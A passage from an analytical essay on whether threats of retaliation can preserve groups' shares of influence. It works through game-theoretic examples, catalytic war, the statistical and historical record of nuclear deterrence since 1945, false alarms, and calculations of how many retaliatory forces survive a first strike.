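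He illustrates this with a small game. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can pass, surrender or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If A passes, B gets the same options, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning. B would press, since pressing is worth 1.8 to it (60% of 3) and passing only 1.5 (half of 3). A can foresee this, so passing is worth 1.2 to A (60% of 2), compared with 1.8 for pressing and 2 for surrendering. A therefore surrenders. B gets everything without either side pressing, even though their buttons are equally good, because A, unlike B, prefers defeat to ruin.

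Wei Dai also thinks that groups may burn resources in a race to claim more, an idea he takes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In his model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning part of what they own. Each wins a fraction of the second galaxy equal to its fraction of the total burned. In equilibrium, each burns 0.25 of a galaxy and ends with 0.75, when an agreement not to race would have given each of them 1. The race wastes a quarter of the total but leaves the shares equal, so a contest can violate Taylor's assumption without changing anyone's share. If the players start with 0.4 and 0.6, they still burn 0.25 each, and the smaller one's share rises from 40% to about 43%.

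Greenblatt doubts that such a race would use up many resources. As he understands it, though he says he has not looked into it seriously, a very small fraction of resources is enough to send out huge numbers of probes at close to the maximum speed, so spending more gains nothing. Another commenter agrees that going faster than 0.99 times the speed of light can't help much. Wei Dai answers that a group could still gain by sending more ships, including warships, and the discussion does not settle the physics.

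His remaining objection may be the most awkward for deterrence. He mentions a hypothetical use of black holes in which doubling the mass a group controls would more than double the value it gets. If value grew with the square of a group's share, half of everything would be worth a quarter of the maximum, while an even chance of getting all of it would be worth half. Two equal groups would then both prefer a war for everything to a secure peace, so neither would want to keep shares constant.

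### When a third group stands by

Now suppose A and B hold 40 units each and a third group, C, holds 20. Each attack destroys 20 units. As before, the first strike costs 2 and retaliation costs 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| B attacks A | 25.6% | 48.7% | 25.6% |
| A retaliates against B | 33.3% | 31.6% | 35.1% |

B gains 8.7 points from an unanswered attack and loses 8.4 if A retaliates, so the threshold for $q$ is about 51%. Without C, the same attacks between two groups of 40 would give a threshold of 92%. The threshold is lower with C because C suffers no damage, so an equal exchange raises C's share and lowers both A's and B's. A still has good reason to retaliate, since this raises its share by 7.7 points, but it raises C's by 9.4.

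The protection lasts only while B can't reach C. If B used up another 2 units to destroy C's 20 as well, it would have 36 units against A's 20. A's retaliation would then leave A with 19 and B with 16. B would hold 46% of what remained, a larger share than it started with, so even certain retaliation by A would not deter the attack. An attacker that worries about losing share to bystanders therefore has a motive to attack them too, and C needs its own retaliatory force to be safe.

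C could also help A resist, but *First They Came for the Others* (2026), a theory of how aggressors divide their victims, explains why it might not. A bystander considers whether the aggressor will come for her later and whether someone else would protect her if it did. Suppose that an aggressor attacks three victims in turn and that at most two can resist together. The second victim can join the first, or she can wait and rely on the third to join her. A stronger third victim makes waiting safer, because it reduces the second victim's loss if she is attacked and may deter that attack altogether. So the first victim may fight alone even though every later victim has an ally. The paper gives an example in which this happens even though all three could have resisted together and would have done better than any pair. In the table, C's existence is enough to deter B, but A shouldn't count on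 C to help it resist.

Bystanders also change who can gain from a settlement. If two states care about absolute resources, some peaceful division leaves both better off than fighting, because war wastes resources. Two groups that care only about shares have no such common interest, because any share one loses goes to the other. Adding C gives A and B a common interest, since they would lose a combined 15 points to C by fighting. But C would not get those points if A and B settled, so the three can't all prefer a settlement. Gallop (2016) likewise regards the rule that there is always some deal all states prefer to war as an artifact of limiting the analysis to two players.

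### Catalytic war

If a war between A and B would raise C's share from 20% to 35%, C may want them to fight. C could spend up to 10.75 of its 20 units provoking them, or lose that many to fallout and disrupted trade, and still end with at least its original share. If C cared only about its expected share, it would accept a risk of up to 43% that the war ended civilization.

A catalytic war is a nuclear war that a third party provokes between two nuclear powers. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) is an early theoretical treatment of the idea. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a major exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. No such war happened, and many people considered the idea unworkable.

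One way to start such a war is to attack one side and let the other take the blame. Suppose that C secretly spends 2 units to destroy 20 of A's, and A retaliates against B. A then has 19 units, B has 20 and C has 18, which is 32% of the total. If B retaliates for what it sees as an unprovoked attack, it destroys the rest of A, and C ends up with 18 of the 37 remaining units. But if A correctly identifies C, C loses everything. Even if B never retaliates, and A always retaliates against either B or C, C gains on average when the chance that A blames B is above about 63%. C therefore has to be good at hiding, and it can't attack this way often, because in the model by Baliga and colleagues a group that attacks more is more likely to be suspected.

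Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that such provocation is becoming more plausible, since a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to attempt it. The Modern War Institute article, which draws on his paper, describes scenarios in which a group feeds manipulated data to two nuclear states so that each blames the other, or a state hires hackers to plant a fake video of a rival's commanders planning a first strike. Such deception would work best in a crisis, when leaders already assume the worst and have little time to check. The article adds that the deception could fail if someone exposes the fake in time or the accused state reassures the other through a back channel.

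These scenarios are fictional. The closest real case in the article is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defense minister replied on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too, and the matter ended when Israel's defense ministry called the report fictitious. The false report drew a threat from a minister but did not lead to a launch. The arithmetic gives C a motive, but C may not act on it if it cares about its own deaths as well as its share.

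### What a deterred peace still allows

Even if deterrence prevents every attack, shares can change. The first reason is that deterrence costs a small country a larger fraction of its output. McGuire put direct American spending on strategic offensive and defensive forces at about $45 billion over the fiscal years 1962–66, a little over 1% of the country's output. For a country with a hundredth of that output, the same forces would have cost more than everything it produced. A small country needs less, but it still needs submarines or hidden missiles that can survive an attack, and these have a minimum price. McGuire expected the price to rise, because more accurate missiles would make a retaliatory force harder to protect.

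Suppose that a survivable force requires 5 units of resources whatever the size of its owner. If three groups with 50, 40 and 10 units each build one, they keep 45, 35 and 5. The smallest group's share falls from 10% to 6%, even if nobody makes a threat, because it spends half its resources while the largest group spends a tenth. If the smallest group alone goes without a force, its share rises to 11%, but others can attack it without fear of retaliation. Building the force is worthwhile for the smallest group only if it would otherwise face a chance of more than 47% of losing everything. For the largest group, the threshold is below 5%.

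Small groups could split the cost of deterrence, though they would then have to agree on when to retaliate, or they could rely on a protector. The comment *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* notes that smaller groups have less incentive to contribute to public goods, such as keeping the risk of extinction low, but benefit equally from what larger groups contribute. By holding back, they may end up with a disproportionate share. Free-riding could therefore offset the disadvantage that the fixed cost of deterrence creates for small groups, but this depends on whether anyone would protect a small group that has no force of its own.

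Shares can also shift through concessions. The political scientist James Fearon modeled bargaining over things, such as territory, that make their owner stronger in later disputes. In his model, wars do not occur, but one state's holdings shrink through a series of small concessions, which Schelling called "salami tactics". The peace depends on three conditions: neither state likes gambling with what is in dispute, the states can divide it as finely as they like, and no small transfer sharply changes the odds of winning a war. A river or mountain range between two states might violate the last condition, because crossing it could suddenly change the military balance.

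A calculation shows how this could happen between A and B. Suppose that each again holds 50 units, and that B seizes one of A's units and is certain to retaliate if A attacks in response. Accepting the loss leaves A with 49%, while fighting leaves it with 48.9% because A is at a disadvantage from striking first. After a second seizure, accepting leaves A with 48% and fighting with 46.8%. After a third, the shares are 47% and 44.7%. Accepting is better each time, and by a growing margin, because the same 25 units of damage hurt a shrinking group more. B's certain retaliation therefore protects its gains as well as its original holdings.

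The largest changes in shares may come from differences in growth. If A grows by 2% a year and B by 5%, a 50/50 split becomes 43/57 after ten years and about 30/70 after thirty, without anyone attacking or taking anything. Copying whatever makes B grow should let A keep up, but in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, Taylor concedes that the best way to gain resources depends on facts such as one's location, and that it isn't obvious how to adapt another group's policy to different circumstances.

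A might also prefer not to copy B. Carlsmith worries that valuing things such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may be inherently uncompetitive against "locust-like" values, which favor growth and power for their own sake. A group that spends part of its income on what it cares about has less to reinvest, and threatening retaliation does not replace that lost investment. Greenblatt thinks strongly locust-like values are unlikely, but much milder differences in values could produce a gap of three points a year if they lasted.

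*3 stages of competition for the long-term future* argues that no economy on Earth could compete with a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of satellites that captures much of the Sun's energy, so whoever built one would control the future. On this view, economic strength on Earth is useful mainly for building a swarm first or for stopping others from building one. If this is right, deterrence could keep every group's share of the Earth's economy constant, but only until one group built a swarm and gained far more influence than the rest.

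Unequal growth also strains deterrence. Powell (1996) finds that the probability of war depends on the gap between each state's share of the benefits and its share of power. When the gap is small, fighting would change the division too little to be worth the losses. If A and B still split territory or votes evenly after thirty years of unequal growth, B would have 70% of the power but only 50% of the benefits. A would then have to concede some of its half or face a higher risk of war.

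A has its own reason to act before then. If it attacks at the start and B cannot retaliate, A will hold 45% after thirty years instead of 30%. If B does retaliate, A will hold 29%. To deter A, B must therefore be about 94.5% likely to retaliate, compared with 93.7% if the two grow at the same rate. If A waits thirty years, it will have about 91 units and B about 216, so destroying 25 of B's would raise A's share by only two points.

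## The historical record of nuclear deterrence since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union were hostile for four decades without openly fighting each other. Many people credit the threat of retaliation. If they are right, this is the best available evidence that such a threat can replace defense, because neither superpower could have stopped more than a small part of a full nuclear attack.

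### The case that mutual vulnerability kept the peace

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz made this case in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that governments start conventional wars because they can persuade themselves that they will win with acceptable losses, and they are often wrong. That mistake is harder to make against a nuclear-armed opponent. An attacker need not estimate how many of the victim's warheads will survive, since a handful landing on its cities would do more damage than any conquest could justify. $L$ is then so large that the condition for deterrence holds even when $q$ is small.

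Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that once each side can destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, neither can win a war in any ordinary sense, however many weapons it adds. He therefore expected peace between the superpowers, few crises, and an advantage for whichever side was defending the existing order. If nuclear rivals behave this way, deterrence should also protect each group's share of influence, at least against force.

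Gavin points out that American policy fits this theory badly. If a few survivable weapons were enough for peace, Washington had little reason to negotiate limits on Soviet missiles, and might have been glad for Moscow to waste money on them. Yet it spent years on arms control and still planned for a nuclear war it could win. Either the balance was more delicate than Jervis thought or American leaders misunderstood it. Jervis took the second view, and titled an earlier book *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*.

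### Peace without the bomb

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller argued that there would probably have been no third world war even without nuclear weapons. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, almost all of them with conventional weapons. Mueller conceded that the memory of the First World War had not prevented the Second, but after 1945 the only countries able to start another were the two big winners, and both were fairly content with what they had. Soviet ideology favored subversion and revolution over direct conquest. Leaders on both sides also believed that a small war in Europe could easily grow into a huge one.

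Mueller argued that American industry would have deterred Stalin even if he had wanted to take Western Europe. The United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and over half a pound of food per Soviet soldier for every day of the war, and still ended the war with more than $90 billion in surplus war goods. Soviet forces might have overrun Western Europe, but they couldn't have stopped the Americans from mobilizing across the Atlantic and wearing the Soviet Union down, as they had Japan.

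Mueller's explanation is still partly about deterrence, since Stalin would have feared American retaliation. But that retaliation would have taken years and required a homeland that the attacker couldn't reach. An offense-dominant weapon would put that homeland within reach, so if Mueller is right about the Cold War, its peace is a poor guide to a world with such weapons. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also counts against his broader claim that major war among developed countries was becoming obsolete, though it doesn't show that the superpowers would have fought without the bomb.

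### What the statistical studies found

Political scientists have compared pairs of states to try to determine whether nuclear weapons deter conflict. Each observation is usually one pair in one year, such as India and Pakistan in 1995, and the researchers test whether pairs with nuclear weapons fight more or less often than other pairs after accounting for factors such as distance, alliances and trade.

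*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that militarized disputes and war are more likely when only one state in a pair has nuclear weapons. When both have them, the odds of war drop steeply, but the two states take more risks in lesser disputes. According to *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward, 2017), a US Air War College paper, Rauchhaus was 95% confident that pairs without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times more likely to go to war than pairs in which both had them.

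In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) reanalyzed the same data and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, nor significantly more or less likely to clash below the level of war. In a blog post about the work, Bell and Miller (2013) wrote that a computational error had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million.

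Steward attributes the trouble to separation, which occurs when the event under study never happens in one of the groups. A standard model estimates how much nuclear weapons multiply the odds of war. If the nuclear pairs have had no wars, the best-fitting multiplier is zero, and the software may report whatever tiny number it has reached when it stops searching. Bell and Miller used a method designed for this situation, which gives a multiplier above zero, but the estimate is very uncertain.

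The choice of comparison is the other problem. In *No paradox here?*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) assembled 566,221 yearly observations of pairs of states between 1954 and 2010. Only 1,115 of these, from 44 pairs, involved two nuclear states, and 25 of the 44 pairs had no militarized conflict. France and Britain count as a nuclear pair, but nobody thinks nuclear weapons keep them from fighting. Most of the non-nuclear pairs are even less informative. Bailo and Goldsmith ask whether anyone should make predictions about Botswana and Costa Rica if both had nuclear weapons.

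A rough calculation shows how much the assumed rate of war matters. If two states picked at random fought once in 5,000 years, 1,115 observations would produce 0.2 wars on average, and there would be an 80% chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons had no effect. The five nuclear pairs with the most conflict supply 193 of the observations. If each pair would have fought once in 50 years without nuclear weapons, we would expect about four wars among them. There was one or none, depending on whether the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan counts. Chance alone would produce one or fewer about a tenth of the time. That is some evidence for deterrence, but the rate of once in 50 years is invented, and no data set contains the true rate.

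Selection effects make the comparison harder still. States in dangerous rivalries are more likely to want nuclear weapons, so pairs of nuclear-armed states may look violent for reasons unrelated to the weapons. Governments also choose which disputes to start, and attacks that deterrence prevented don't appear in the data.

Later studies have asked narrower questions:

- Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and tried to correct for selection. Opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in turning to violence, but crises were about as common.
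- Suh (2022), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalyzed Bell and Miller's data. They had found that a nuclear state has more low-level conflicts with non-nuclear ones, apparently because its interests expand. Suh found that this result depended on pooling very different pairs of states, and that states with nuclear weapons were less likely to be the target of military disputes.
- Suh (2024), in *Achieving Minimum Deterrence*, objects that most studies treat every nuclear state as able to hit every opponent. Coding whether a state's missiles and aircraft could reach the other country significantly changed earlier results.

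Together, these studies favor a modest deterrent effect over none, but they disagree mostly because they compare different pairs of states. There have been too few wars for better methods to make up for that.

### Stability at the top, violence below

If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel free to fight smaller ones. Glenn Snyder described this in a 1965 essay, and scholars call it the stability-instability paradox. For example, a government might value a border raid at 5 and count a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. If it sees a 1% chance that the raid leads to nuclear war, the expected loss is 10, so it does not raid. If both sides' forces are so secure that the chance is only 0.1%, the expected loss is 1 and the raid becomes attractive.

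Jervis was skeptical because he thought a challenger could never be sure that fighting would stay under control, so small wars would always carry some nuclear risk. The political scientist Robert Powell reached a different version of the paradox with a formal model in 2015. In it, a state that brings more conventional force into a dispute is more likely to win but also more likely to set off a nuclear war. That danger restrains the state with the stronger army, and a weaker state that cares more about the dispute can exploit this. Small wars therefore happen in Powell's model because nuclear war is likely enough to frighten the stronger side, rather than because it is unlikely, as in Snyder's version. Powell's example is Pakistan, which he thought could pursue low-level conflict over Kashmir because the risk of escalation discouraged India from using its larger army.

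A formal model also supports Snyder's version. In Trager's (2024) *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, each side's incentive to strike first depends on the other's second-strike capability and on what each expects the other to do. When either side has an incentive to strike first, conventional war becomes much less likely. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflicts, which earlier studies overlooked.

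Bailo and Goldsmith instead built an artificial comparison for each of three rivalries. For India and Pakistan, they combined other pairs of states, weighted to match the two countries' record of conflict up to 1990, when Pakistan became a nuclear state by their dating. This gave an estimate of the conflict to expect without Pakistan's bomb. Actual conflict was higher, as the paradox predicts. China and India did not fight more after both had nuclear weapons, and neither did North Korea and the United States. Powell's conditions explain the first two results, since Pakistan cares more than India about Kashmir, while neither China nor India cares much about their disputed border. They don't explain the third, since North Korea, like Pakistan, faces a stronger opponent and has more at stake.

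### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

Several states have attacked a nuclear power or land that it held.

| Attack | Did the attacker have nuclear weapons? | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Syria against Israel, October 1973 | No | Land that Israel had occupied since 1967 | Israel counterattacked with conventional forces, but Egypt kept a strip of the Sinai |
| Argentina against Britain, April 1982 | No | The Falkland Islands, home to about 1,800 people | Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands in June |
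| Pakistan against India, 1999 | Yes | Mountain positions near Kargil, in Indian-held Kashmir | India recovered them without crossing the line that divides Kashmir |
| Ukraine against Russia, August 2024 | No | Part of Russia's Kursk region | Russia retook nearly all of it by spring 2025 |
| India against Pakistan, May 2025 | Yes | Alleged militant sites, then air bases | Both sides agreed to a ceasefire after four days |
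| Ukraine against Russia, June 2025 | No | Long-range bombers at air bases deep inside Russia | Russia answered with conventional missiles and drones |

No defender used a nuclear weapon, and every attacker stopped far short of threatening the other state's survival. Ukraine's incursion, the first large invasion of Russian soil since the Second World War, took less than 0.01% of Russia's territory. Even so, these cases are a problem for the view that a tiny chance of nuclear retaliation deters almost anything. An attacker that stands to gain 1 and lose 1,000 should hold back if $q$ exceeds about 0.1%. Argentina's rulers must have thought the chance was lower than that, or valued the islands very highly. They had reason to think it was low, because a nuclear strike over a distant colony would have done Britain far more harm than losing the colony. The factor $w$, the chance that the victim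 chooses to retaliate, depends on how much the attack threatens.

Deterrence may explain why attackers limited their aims, but there are other explanations. In 1973, Egypt's army planned to hold only a strip along the Suez Canal, under the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles. It might have done the same against an Israel without nuclear weapons, because it could not protect its troops further east.

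Historians of Kargil have the same difficulty explaining India's restraint. The Indian army chief at the time attributed it to concern for world opinion. Sumit Ganguly, a scholar of South Asia, finds this implausible, given the angry public mood and an approaching election, and thinks fear of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal was the main reason. In *Restraining Kargil* (2013), Gerchicoff also considers nuclear deterrence the most compelling explanation. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence is enough to decide between these accounts.

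India's later conduct suggests that whatever was restraining it has weakened. In 2019 its aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan proper. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir, India attacked sites in Pakistan's most populous province and then air bases, including one near the Pakistani army's headquarters. Pakistan struck back at Indian bases. If the risk of escalation had been protecting Pakistan, as in Powell's model, India seems to have decided that it could take more of that risk than it had thought in 1999.

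In the war in Ukraine, Russia's nuclear threats have affected outside countries more than the two armies. Early on, President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert, which many observers took as a warning to NATO. No NATO country sent its army to fight. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the introduction to an essay collection, fear of nuclear use also led the Biden administration to limit the advanced weapons it supplied. Ukraine responded to these limits by developing its own cruise missiles and drones.

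Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases came closest to the kind of strike that deterrence theorists fear, because the bombers were part of Russia's retaliatory force. Ukraine hid small drones in trucks, drove them near the bases and launched them there. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps ten. Under its published doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons if an attack hits sites that its nuclear response depends on. It did not use them, probably in part because its missiles on land and in submarines were untouched and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to exploit the damage. Russia might see the same losses very differently if the United States inflicted them during a crisis.

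### Two false alarms

The cases so far involve governments deciding whether to attack. Deterrence can also fail without such a decision, and at least twice it depended on a single officer's doubts.

In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, raised an alarm over an intruder, which turned out to be a bear. The alarm spread to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signaling that war had begun, and pilots prepared to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer realized the mistake in time to stop them.

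On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Relations were especially bad because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning center, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He did not expect an American attack to begin with only five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

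Neither error would have led straight to nuclear war. The interceptors carried weapons meant for Soviet bombers, and Petrov's superiors, not Petrov, would have decided whether to launch. But both men had to doubt the equipment or signal indicating that war had started. Although human hesitation lowers $w$ and so weakens the threat of retaliation, it also prevented mistaken retaliation. A machine built to retaliate without hesitation would lack this safeguard.

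These incidents give only a loose idea of the yearly chance of failure. Two false alarms in the 77 years from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 to 2026 would imply a yearly chance of 1% only if each had a 38% chance of causing a nuclear war, which seems much too high for the bear. If there were 60 comparable incidents, an average chance of 1.3% each would be enough. Bennett doubts that research will produce clear point estimates of nuclear risk, though it may show which paths to nuclear use deserve more attention.

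The absence of a nuclear war rules out surprisingly little. Steward shows that it is consistent with one such war per century on average. A small yearly chance $p$ compounds over $n$ years to

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is about 63%.

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
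| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only twice as likely if the yearly chance of one is 0.1% as it is if the chance is 1%, so the record barely helps to distinguish a fairly safe world from one that will probably have a nuclear war within a century. It does make yearly chances much above 4% hard to believe. The calculation assumes a constant yearly chance, but the chance was surely higher in October 1962 than in 1995. The record is also biased, because a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it.

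Even 0.1% a year compounds to the same 63% over a thousand years. Steward concludes that governments should try to limit the damage from a nuclear attack as well as its probability, because they can calculate the effect of shelters or missile defenses better than they can predict an adversary's intentions. The usual objection, from Schelling, is that a country that starts to build effective defenses gives its rival a reason to attack before they are finished.

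### What happened to shares

The Soviet Union lost much of its influence without suffering a nuclear attack. Share of world output is a rough but measurable proxy for share of influence. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the Soviet Union produced 9.6% of the world's output in 1950, 9.4% in 1973 and about 7.3% in 1990. It dissolved in 1991, and by 1998 its successor states together produced about 3.4%. Russia kept the nuclear arsenal but had only about half of the Soviet population.

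The arsenal did not prevent this, because no one was attacking. The Soviet economy grew more slowly than those of its competitors, and a gap of a few percentage points a year compounds, as in the earlier example of groups with unequal growth. Deterrence may even have contributed by adding to military spending, which Western analysts put at around 15% of Soviet output in the 1980s, against about 6% in the much larger US economy. Nuclear forces were only part of that spending.

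The arsenal also did not let the Soviet leadership make up the loss by threats. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, cited by Bell and Miller, found that nuclear weapons do little to help their owners coerce others. Higgins and colleagues examined crises between nuclear states and found no adequate evidence that having more weapons helps a state prevail, although having an assured second strike was associated with winning. They caution that the data set is too small for strong conclusions. If these findings hold, nuclear weapons are better for keeping what a state has than for taking more, which suits a group that wants to preserve its share.

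Japan's share of world output rose over the same period, from 3.0% in 1950 to about 8.6% in 1990 on Maddison's figures. It had no nuclear weapons, spent about 1% of its output on defense and relied on an American promise to protect it. West Germany also prospered under an American guarantee. The Soviet Union never attacked a member of NATO, and North Korea has not invaded the South again since the South signed a defense treaty with the United States in 1953. Some states therefore lost nothing by going without a retaliatory force, and doing so probably helped them grow.

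Others relied on weaker promises. In January 1973 President Richard Nixon privately assured South Vietnam's president that the United States would respond "with full force" if the North broke the peace agreement. When the North conquered the South in 1975, the United States did not intervene. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and in return the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders, but none of them promised to fight for it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

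It is hard to tell whether formal treaties with troops on the ground protect states better than mere assurances, because protectors give their firmest guarantees to the allies they value most and might have defended those allies without a treaty. Suh observes in *Nuclear balance and extended deterrence* that surprisingly few researchers have tested even the popular belief that a protector's promises are more credible when it has more nuclear weapons than its opponent. A state choosing between its own arsenal and someone else's guarantee has only a handful of precedents. Ukraine's bad experience with assurances is a reason to prefer the arsenal, though it is unclear whether Ukraine could have kept one, since Moscow controlled the launch codes.

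## Calculations of whether retaliatory forces survive a first strike

An arsenal deters only if enough of it would still work after an attack. The factor $s$ represents this survival in the retaliation probability $q = s \times a \times w$. Analysts can estimate $s$ from physical quantities, such as how often missiles hit their targets and how many submarines are at sea, and have tried to since the 1950s.

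### Six hurdles

The RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter, in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), thought most of his contemporaries had skipped this calculation and believed that two nuclear powers deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had imagined a Soviet Union with 10,000 warheads and a missile for each, facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, and concluded that only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter assumed that the ten bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could survive a blast anywhere outside the bomb crater. The Soviets could fire 1,000 missiles at each base, so he estimated that even if each missile had only a 1.4% chance of destroying its target, a bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving.

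Wohlstetter named six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably through years of peace, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. The chances of clearing the five wartime hurdles multiply. If each weapon has an 80% chance of clearing each one, about 33 weapons out of 100 destroy their targets. If the chance of surviving the attack drops to 10% and the others stay at 80%, about 4 do.

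No weapon did well at every hurdle. Submarines were hard to find but also hard to send orders to, and their missiles were small and inaccurate. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. With good blast shelters it would take about 60, and with shelters deep in rock perhaps more than 1,000.

Buying more of everything would not have protected the retaliatory force either. A squadron of heavy bombers cost about $500 million over five years, and one Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million might destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favor. So a retaliatory force can itself face an offense-dominant weapon, and its owner has to hide, move or harden the force rather than trying to outspend the attacker. Wohlstetter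 thought this was feasible, and much easier than protecting cities.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one and a 90% chance of destroying it once found. Each launcher is then destroyed with probability 0.81, and 19 survive on average. If the launchers' fates are independent, the chance that none survives is $0.81^{100}$, which is below one in a billion. If the attacker improves both chances to 99%, the probability of destroying each launcher rises to about 0.98. About 2 then survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 13%.

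Whether 19 launchers are enough depends on how much damage the attacker would find unacceptable. If ten launchers could do that much, the chance of having at least ten left is above 99%. If it takes 25, the chance of having enough left is only about 8%. A force therefore has a different value of $s$ for each level of retaliation.

The most worrying assumption is that each launcher survives or fails independently of the others. The launchers may share a radio network, a fuel supply or a parking lot, so one failure could disable many of them.

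| How launchers are lost | Average number able to fire | Chance that none can |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently, with probability 0.81 | 19 | Below 1 in a billion |
| As above, with a 10% chance that communications fail for all | 17 | 10% |
| Each independently, with probability 0.98 | 2 | 13% |
| In ten garrisons of ten, each garrison with probability 0.98 | 2 | 82% |
| All together, with probability 0.98 | 2 | 98% |

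In the second row, losing communications barely changes the average but raises the chance of no retaliation more than a hundred-million-fold. The last three rows have the same average but very different consequences. This is the reason to keep different kinds of forces, such as silos, submarines and bombers. If each kind has an independent 20% chance of failing completely, all three fail 0.8% of the time. But if they also depend on one command system with a 10% chance of failing, the chance of total failure is almost 11%, and adding a fourth kind of weapon would lower it only to about 10%.

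### Estimates for Russia and China

Most published estimates come from exchange models, which simulate one side firing at the other's forces. NRDC (2001), a study by an American environmental group, modeled an American attack on Russia. Its inputs were the number, type, yield and alert level of the warheads, and the range, flight time, accuracy and reliability of the missiles and bombers carrying them.

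Accuracy matters most against missile silos. A common approximation for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

$$p = 1 - 0.5^{(r/e)^2},$$

where $r$ is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and $e$ is the distance within which half of all warheads land. If the two are equal, $p$ is 50%. Doubling the explosive power raises $p$ to only 67%, because $r$ grows with the cube root of the yield, whereas halving $e$ raises it to 94%. Now suppose that 90% of missiles work and the attacker sends two at each silo. Halving $e$ then cuts the number of survivors among 100 silos from about 30 to about 2.

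In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) used a simple exchange model to argue that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, meaning that it could conceivably disarm Russia or China with a first strike. This result is well known and much disputed. Lieber and Press (2016) wrote in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that they had chosen Russia as the hardest case. During the Cold War, the same kind of model had shown that neither superpower could disarm the other. The newer result differed mainly because guidance had improved, though smaller arsenals also gave the attacker fewer targets.

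The result applies to a surprise attack on Russian forces on peacetime alert. Mother Jones (2006) reported that the model assumed American weapons would be much less accurate and reliable than expected, while Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* calls several of its assumptions optimistic. Both may be right, since a model can understate how well the missiles work and overstate the chance that the attack goes unnoticed.

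Lieber and Press had pointed out that Russia had 58% fewer long-range land-based missiles and 80% fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union in its last days. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian forces, replied in *Open to question* (2006) that they relied on questionable assumptions about the status of these forces. The reductions alone don't show that Russia couldn't retaliate, because a fleet that has shrunk by 80% can still do so if one submarine is at sea and the attacker doesn't know where.

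According to Pimpale, a 1983 American government study found that a new and very accurate type of missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. To leave fewer than one survivor on average, the attack would need a chance above 99.93% of destroying each silo.

Wu Riqiang's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) used a simplified exchange model and found that China's ability to retaliate after a first strike had been, and remained, far from assured. Wu concluded that China had set a low standard for effective deterrence, relying on the attacker's doubt that it could destroy the whole force. A small force can create that doubt. If an attacker destroys each of 20 launchers with probability 0.9, it has a 12% chance of destroying them all. With 50 launchers the chance is 0.5%, so a modest expansion makes total loss much less likely, as long as each launcher's survival is independent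 of the others'.

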